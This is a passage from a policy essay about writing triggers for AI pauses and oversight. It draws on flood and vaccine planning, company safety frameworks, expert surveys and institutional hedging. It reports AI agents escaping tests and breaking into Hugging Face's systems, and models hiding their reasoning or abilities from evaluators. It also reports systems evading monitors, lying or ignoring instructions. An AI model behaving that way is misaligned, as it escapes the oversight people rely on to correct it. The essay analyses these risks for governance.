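The best-known working example is the plan to protect London from tidal floods until 2100. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain that the planners started with the limits of the flood defences instead of a forecast. They asked how far the water could rise before the walls, the Thames Barrier (a row of movable gates across the river) and a modified Barrier would each fail, then worked out sequences of measures to cope with each limit. Scientists later cut their worst case for the rise in extreme water levels by 2100 from 4.2 metres to 2.7, but this did not change the plan's near-term decisions.

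The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, lists ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, so the Agency set a limit of 50 a year on average. By 2021 the Barrier had closed almost 200 times in nearly 40 years, or about five times a year, which is far below the limit. But raising the riverside walls takes so long that the Agency has to act on projections. Sea level had risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 mm a year since 1911.

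Staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, changed several dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new deadlines:

| Decision or work | Original plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
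| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new Barrier working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Time needed to plan higher defences downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The last row involves no change in the sea. The downstream defences still have to be ready by 2040, but planning takes longer than the Agency had thought, so planning must start by 2030 instead of 2035. The Barrier decision also moved ten years earlier to leave enough time for planning and approval. AI planners should therefore review their lead times as often as they review the technology. A pause that relies on a new inspectorate may need an earlier trigger simply because hiring is slow.

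Sea level is much easier to use as a signpost than AI. It changes by millimetres a year, nobody has a reason to fake tide gauge readings, and a review every five years is enough, whereas AI would need one every few months. Adaptive plans also have a short record. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers and found that the approach is moving from theory into practice, but that governments still have to work out long-term planning and funding. Without that funding, a government could reach a trigger in 2040 and have no money for the measure it was meant to start.

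### A vaccine with no trigger

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu. American health officials feared a pandemic and planned to vaccinate nearly the whole population before the next flu season. A new health secretary later commissioned a study of the episode from Neustadt and Fineberg. *The Swine Flu Affair* found that officials had not separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to people.

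Ordering the vaccine and injecting it had different deadlines and risks. Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, so the government had to order it in the spring. Injections couldn't be undone, but they could wait until there was a reason to give them. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the government's advisory committee, later told Neustadt and Fineberg, "If you don't need to give it, don't." He had asked what new information would make the group switch from vaccinating people to stockpiling the vaccine, but the group never set a trigger.

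Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection. The flu never came back, but doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kill. The government stopped the programme that December, and public health authorities lost credibility.

The officials argued against stockpiling because flu might spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The World Health Organization recommended waiting, but partly because its member states couldn't make enough vaccine, and its plan relied on patchy surveillance. A stockpile with a trigger would have worked only if a second outbreak had left enough time to vaccinate people. Even so, the officials could have estimated that time and reviewed the question in September, after months without another outbreak. A government that builds the means to pause AI should likewise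 record that using them is a separate decision.

### Writing a trigger for AI

A good trigger is observable, meaning that two judges with opposite views would agree on whether it had happened. Such triggers are hard to write. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A plan that used the question's wording as its trigger would not have changed after one of the strongest government interventions so far.

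A trigger should also be hard to game. A developer that runs its own tests can choose easy ones, or train a model on similar questions until the score is a poor measure of the model's abilities. Outside evaluators who use several different tests are harder to fool, though a capable model might hide its abilities from them too.

Both camps should agree on the trigger before anything happens, because afterwards each may interpret the event in its own way. The agreement should name the action, the official who must take it, and the date when it ends. For example:

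> If two of three named evaluators report that an AI system outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long AI research projects, the technology minister will place inspectors in the leading laboratories within 30 days. The order ends after a year unless parliament renews it.

Sceptics could accept this because the first step is fairly cheap and expires unless renewed. Those who are more worried would get inspectors into the laboratories while there may still be time to do more.

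### Which signs would move whom

| Possible trigger | Effect on sceptics | Effect on the concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Raises a very low estimate to about 1% | Raises it further; finding nothing lowers it |
| AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | Makes much faster progress more plausible, but not catastrophe | Little, since many expect it |
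| AI causes serious incidents | Some increase, from a low level | Unclear, because a strong public reaction may reassure them |
| Rapid economic growth | Almost none on catastrophe | Almost none on catastrophe |

The 2023 collaboration suggests that dangerous-capability tests are the best of these for catastrophic risk, although they would only slightly narrow the gap between low and high estimates. They also give early warning, since evaluators can find an ability before anyone uses it to do harm.

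Automation of AI research is more useful as a trigger for oversight than for a halt, because it would change sceptics' minds about the speed of AI progress but not about the risk of catastrophe. METR's pilot survey also asked about a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers, a sign that worked less well than success on month-long projects. If the panel agreed, the experts in the survey would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more doubtful, evidently because they trust a demonstration more than a panel's opinion.

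Progress in AI has already changed the views of some people worried about its risks. In November 2026, jefftk (2026) wrote in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project now expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop of AI improving AI, to start in 2027. If that forecast is right, the trigger for any measure with an 18-month lead time should already have gone off.

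A government should track the rate of incidents relative to use, or set a threshold for severity, because ten times as many people using equally safe AI agents would have about ten times as many accidents. But severe incidents may come late. If AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees only a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Combined with the panel's forecasts for 2050, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 for the median expert and 18% for the median superforecaster. A plan that waits for such an event will therefore probably do nothing for the next five years.

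Economic indicators change later still. A government that waited for world energy use to double within a year, one of the extreme events in METR's survey, would have missed its chance to prepare. Employment and wage figures are good triggers for retraining or unemployment support, because job losses and wage cuts build up gradually and the government can still help after they begin.

### When companies set their own thresholds

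The largest AI companies already have trigger systems, which they call safety frameworks. Each company describes dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests its new models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company has to add stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further.

Anthropic used its system in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections meant for models past a weapons threshold. The company had not established that the model was past the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out from its tests. Treating doubt as a trigger was sensible for a danger that is hard to measure. But about a week earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might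 try to steal one.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its framework, revised that April, also lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level to leave time for a response. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one of these thresholds, for help with weapons of mass destruction. It added safeguards before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level.

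In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop training a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The company argued that one developer pausing would do little good if the others carried on. Later that year it voluntarily held back its Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panellists saw the Mythos decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous-capability threshold and that governments would soon step in. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

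In the 2025 cases, when a model passed or neared a threshold, the company added safeguards and could still release it. Stopping would cost a company far more, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. Its reason is fair, but it means that a company should not control a trigger that would make it lose customers to a competitor. A government can still use the companies' tests as signposts, as long as it writes the thresholds itself and requires every developer to follow them.

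### Whether the warning will come in time

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that waiting for clearer evidence can work. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He chose this figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, because several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that they should pause AI development now.

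Irving believes an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination among AI agents. Concealment is the greatest problem for a trigger because it makes the test least reliable when it matters most. If hidden reasoning cut the hit rate in the minister's example from 80% to 30%, a positive result would raise the estimated risk only to 40%, which is too low to justify the pause.

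In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also wants governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that there have already been warnings and governments have not responded well enough.

Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists, by contrast, expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. Events in 2026 partly support this. The US government restricted access to two models in June, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without causing a catastrophe, so at least some failures happen early and are survivable. But the US restricted the models only after they had been released, and company leaders' support for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to a date or an action.

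Both sides face what the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma", according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*. Acting on weak evidence can do harm, and so can waiting for strong evidence. A planner can make the dispute more precise by raising the risk in the minister's figures to Irving's 50%. Pausing now then loses 20 on average, assuming that an early pause does as much harm and gives as much protection as a late one. Preparing now and pausing only after the sign loses 16.5 if every true warning comes in time, and 21.3 if none does. Waiting therefore has the lower average loss if more than about a quarter of true warnings come in time.

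Irving's 50% estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to justify pausing now. His case also depends on his claim about timing, which someone with a much lower estimate could share. Nobody has a good estimate of how many true warnings would come in time, but the planner can ask both camps for theirs. The number depends partly on the government, which could act on some later warnings if it shortened its lead times.

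A government that expects to miss the warning can reverse the trigger, so that a restriction starts on a fixed date unless evaluators can rule out the danger. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 worked in much the same way. Such a rule would restrict nearly every dangerous system, but also many harmless ones, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. At a 10% risk, using the rule to order the minister's pause is worthwhile only if it would trigger the pause in fewer than about 13% of manageable worlds. The minister should therefore use it for less disruptive steps, such as inspections or extra security. At Irving's 50%, the pause would be worthwhile even if the rule triggered it in every manageable world.

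## How institutions have reacted, and how well they are hedged

Before ministers can set a trigger, an official has to tell them that the experts disagree. The official could write "our experts put the risk between 0.1% and 20%" or "half our experts say 0.1% and half say 20%". Both cover the same range, but experiments suggest people react to them differently.

### When advisers contradict each other

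Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) reports three studies of how people respond to two sources who agree on a vague message, compared with two who contradict each other. Participants clearly preferred the sources who agreed when they stood to gain something, but split almost evenly when the outcome was bad. In both cases they found the contradictory sources less credible, so a minister may trust AI experts less simply because the experts disagree.

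Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested professionals who price risks for a living. They asked 80 American insurers, most of them actuaries, what they would charge to cover homes against a flood, hurricane or fire that would do $100,000 of damage. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly risk:

| What the two firms said | Average one-year premium |
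|---|---|
| Both said 1% | Baseline |
| Both said between 0.5% and 2% | 25% higher |
| One said 0.5%, the other 2% | 30% higher |

The insurers charged more when the risk was uncertain. When experts disagreed, the insurers charged 14% more for hurricanes and 8.5% more for floods than when experts agreed on a range, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fires they charged 8% less, and that difference was significant.

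Even the 25% increase may have little to do with fear of uncertainty. The 1% baseline is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their plain average is 1.25%, so an insurer who used the plain average would have raised the premium by 25%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). Median premiums rose by at least 50%, so the insurers probably did dislike uncertainty, though less than the averages suggest.

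How officials present the options also matters. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated conflicting information much like a vague range when they saw it alone, but overwhelmingly chose the range when offered both. Experiments in *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty* found that people disliked conflicting information partly because it made the sources seem less credible. When the researchers prevented that loss of credibility, the aversion weakened or disappeared.

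The chair of an expert committee will be tempted to merge two opposed estimates into one agreed range. Ministers would find a single range more believable, but it would hide the split. Explaining each camp's main reason before giving the numbers might protect the advisers' credibility without hiding anything.

### What security officials think

Officials also disagree among themselves. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the sample may include too many people who were already worried.

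The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered at both ends. Some of that split may come from the wording. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers is temporarily outside human control, and OpenAI disclosed an event like that six days after the survey closed. Two respondents who agreed about the risks could reasonably answer 75% and 15% if the first had such an escape in mind and the second was thinking of a permanent takeover.

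The respondents gave lower figures for catastrophe. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues emphasise that 61% of officials put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept, but that figure covers only the 56 who gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk above their own limit, 9 put it in the same range as the limit, and 22 put it below. These officials were therefore close to evenly divided, and the other half of the sample can't be counted on either side.

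They agreed much more about particular uses of AI. Almost all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the general choice between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, with only 2% strongly in favour of speed.

Respondents had little confidence in their own institutions. In written answers, they said the government had no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. Asked about the main gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% chose slow response. Few of the foreign policy experts in the CFR survey expected institutions to keep pace.

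### Four common failures

A government that waits for experts to agree keeps postponing its decision without setting a deadline or saying what evidence would end the wait. California is a mild example. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence, and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law. California would still have no law if he had waited for the experts to agree, but he wanted only better evidence, so the delay was short and probably did little harm.

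If a government is planning for an average that nobody believes, its central assumption will be one that hardly any adviser would defend. There seems to be no documented case of a government doing this with AI risk. But an official could easily use the security survey to brief a minister that "experts expect a 33% chance of losing control" without mentioning that the estimates cluster above and below that figure.

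When decision-makers pick the expert whose advice suits their existing policy, they give only that camp's reasons. The closest AI example is the US government's reliance on industry. Several respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that officials lack the technical skill to check what AI companies tell them, which lets the companies shape policy. The respondents were describing a habit, which doesn't prove that any particular decision went wrong. Secrecy makes such cases harder to find. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI in August 2026 but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't see whose advice went into it.

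The last failure is to swing from one camp to the other after an incident. An institution that does this changes policy sharply after an event whose meaning nobody had agreed on beforehand, and often returns gradually to its old policy. The closest examples are two pauses at OpenAI. The company stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also added lasting controls, so it did more than react and then return to its earlier practice. No government has clearly swung in this way yet.

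### The evidence dilemma

Governments have some excuse for hesitating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the "evidence dilemma" to AI changing quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, and those that wait may leave society exposed.

More than 100 experts, including people on both sides of the AI debate, contributed to the report, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was one of the writers. Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. The report makes no policy recommendations.

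On several disputed questions, Bengio and colleagues explain what each side assumes instead of offering an average. For example, some economists expect AI to have a modest effect on total employment, while others expect large falls in jobs and wages. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. They also note that rules may be premature if AI is adopted more slowly than policymakers assumed, or too weak if it is adopted faster.

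For progress up to 2030, the report uses four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some hours-long tasks quickly, but is unreliable and needs a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
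| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and say that planning for several of them is "essential". Four scenarios are much more useful to a minister than one vague range. But the paper doesn't say how likely each one is, so ministers can cite the first to justify doing nothing or the last to justify emergency powers.

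The report also dates quickly, because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. It concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defines as people having no clear way to regain control. In July 2026 the UK government-funded Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reported incidents, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). These include AI systems lying or ignoring instructions, which falls far short of the report's definition, and wider use and more publicity could explain part of the rise. Still, a government that relied on an annual report would have missed most of the year's evidence.

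About two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a brief on it, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel gives two readings of the breach. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, which is a good model for an official briefing. It also claims that the traditional approach to safeguards "is unravelling", but one breach can't establish that, even alongside the wider research the panel cites.

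The evidence dilemma is less severe for measures such as incident reporting and independent testing. They produce the evidence that governments are waiting for, and governments can drop them with little loss if they prove useless. The dilemma is most severe for measures that are expensive, hard to undo and unlikely to produce much evidence.

### Five questions for every measure

A planner can check how well a government or company is hedged by asking the same questions about each of its measures:

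1. In which camp's world does it help?
2. What does it cost if the other camp is right?
3. Can anyone reverse it?
4. What evidence would change it?
5. Who has to act, and do they have the power?

The table gives brief answers for the main arrangements in place or on the way in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Helps most if | Cost if that is wrong | Reversible? | What could change it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
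| California and New York laws | Either camp is right | Some paperwork for large developers | Yes | Incident reports | State officials, after an incident |
| Illinois audits | Either camp is right | Fees, and perhaps false confidence | Yes | Audit findings | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Either camp is right | Paperwork and later releases in Europe | Yes, but slowly | Evaluations and serious incidents | European Commission |
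| Government AI security institutes | Either camp is right | Staff and computing | Yes | Test results | Institutes test, but ministers decide |
| US–China incident channel | The concerned are right | Very little | Yes | Experience of using it | Both governments |
| OpenAI's halt system | The concerned are right | Some lost research time | Yes | False alarms and missed ones | OpenAI |
| US refusal to slow down | AI is powerful and stays controllable | Possibly permanent loss of control | The policy is, its effects may not be | No stated condition | President and Congress |

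California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November). It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of any covered company's revenue, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

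*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which start in 2028, would be useful whether the low or the high estimates of risk are right, but a lot could happen inside an AI lab before the first one.

These state laws are good at producing information but much weaker at stopping an incident, because a report that arrives 72 hours after an agent has escaped mainly helps prevent future escapes.

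The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. These powers let a public body restrain AI companies, but they work through access to that market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only for research inside an American laboratory, as happens in the dangerous part of *AI 2027*.

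Government AI security institutes, such as the one in Britain, could help close that gap by testing models before release. Testing is popular with officials, and 74% of respondents to the security survey gave it one of the top two ratings for reducing catastrophic risk. But the institutes generally depend on companies' cooperation and can't forbid a release. An institute that finds a dangerous ability has to persuade a minister or the company to act. Its government should therefore decide before the next test what orders it would issue in response to each result.

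*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports the announcement of an incident channel between the two countries. The channel requires little of either country and could stop one from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. How much it helps will depend on which incidents each side agrees to report and how soon, and neither can report incidents that its own companies have failed to notice.

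OpenAI's halt system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company also requires evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These serious precautions cover internal use, which most laws miss. Their weakest point is detection, because if monitors take a day to notice a problem, it can continue for that day before anyone orders a stop. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories locked their systems down quickly after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

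OpenAI also controls the switch alone and can rewrite the rules, just as companies can rewrite the capability thresholds in their frameworks. Its rivals can carry on while it pauses. In the Axios article, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Audits would let the public find out whether the switch works, so OpenAI's support for restraint would be easier to believe if it also supported them.

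### Why Washington refuses to slow down

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the federal government's main reason for not pausing AI: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January 2026, takes the same position. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

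The policy of racing to build advanced AI before rivals is a bet that AI will be powerful enough to decide the balance between countries and safe enough to build at full speed. A rival's lead matters more than everything else only if AI is extraordinarily powerful, and the race is then worth winning only if the winner can control what it has built. The policy sounds sceptical about AI risk, but it doesn't fit the sceptical camp's view that AI is a normal technology that takes decades to spread. If that view is right, a country can fall a few months behind and recover.

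Bessent has a good argument against pausing alone, and employees of the leading AI companies made a similar point when they asked for tools to slow down together. But it is a poor argument against a pause that both countries observe and can verify. The government could use the new dialogue to investigate whether China would refuse such a pause, instead of assuming the answer.

Officials also haven't said what test result, incident or Chinese offer would make them reconsider their refusal. They could set a condition without slowing down today, for example by promising to seek a joint pause if independent evaluators found that leading models could reliably evade their monitors. Only 2% of the practitioners surveyed strongly favoured speed over safety, so such a condition might have a good deal of support inside the government.

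### The least insured future

Institutions are best prepared for a future in which AI improves steadily and causes visible harm, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In that future, companies would report incidents, auditors would find some of the causes, and legislators would have time to correct the rules.

Institutions are much less prepared for rapid progress inside a laboratory, which the state and EU laws barely cover. No public authority in the United States seems to have a tested way to stop a dangerous training run at several companies at once. For anyone in the concerned camp, this is the scenario with the largest losses and the weakest protection.

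The same laws could also miss a slow loss of control. In the security survey, 39% of respondents ranked the gradual handover of decisions to AI among the top three threats. An agency might let its AI system draft options at first, later recommend one, and eventually carry it out, until no one on staff could do the work without it. None of these steps would count as an incident, so the agency would have to check for this dependence deliberately, for example by having staff work without AI one day a month.

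AI could also disappoint. In the OECD's first scenario, progress stalls because methods reach their limits, computing power runs short or investment drops sharply. Companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned that trouble in one part of this financing could spread to others.

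The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that data-centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised US GDP by about 0.6%. Losing that gain would cost nearly $200 billion a year, and a financial crisis would cost more. If, for illustration, a bust had a 20% chance of happening and would do £150 billion of damage, the expected loss would be £30 billion. A severe AI outcome costing £1 trillion, as in the earlier examples, has an expected loss of £1.2 billion at the median sceptic's probability of 0.12% and £200 billion at the median concerned participant's 20%. On these figures, the bust has the larger expected loss for anyone who puts the risk of a severe outcome below 3%.

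Sceptics therefore have a strong reason to want protection against a bust, and people worried about advanced AI should want it too, since £30 billion is worth insuring whatever else happens. Central banks and financial regulators already have tools for this, such as tests of whether lenders could survive a crash, so the risk of a bust is better covered than the risk of a runaway system inside a laboratory. But the AI laws and the Pentagon's plan to adopt AI quickly do little about it. A department that replaced experienced staff with AI agents would be in trouble if the agents stayed unreliable or their supplier went bankrupt.

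A bust could even make AI more dangerous. A failing laboratory might cut its security staff first, and its creditors could end up owning the weights of a powerful model. Governments could agree now on who would take charge of those weights, and require the largest developers to set aside enough money to keep their models' weights secure for a year.
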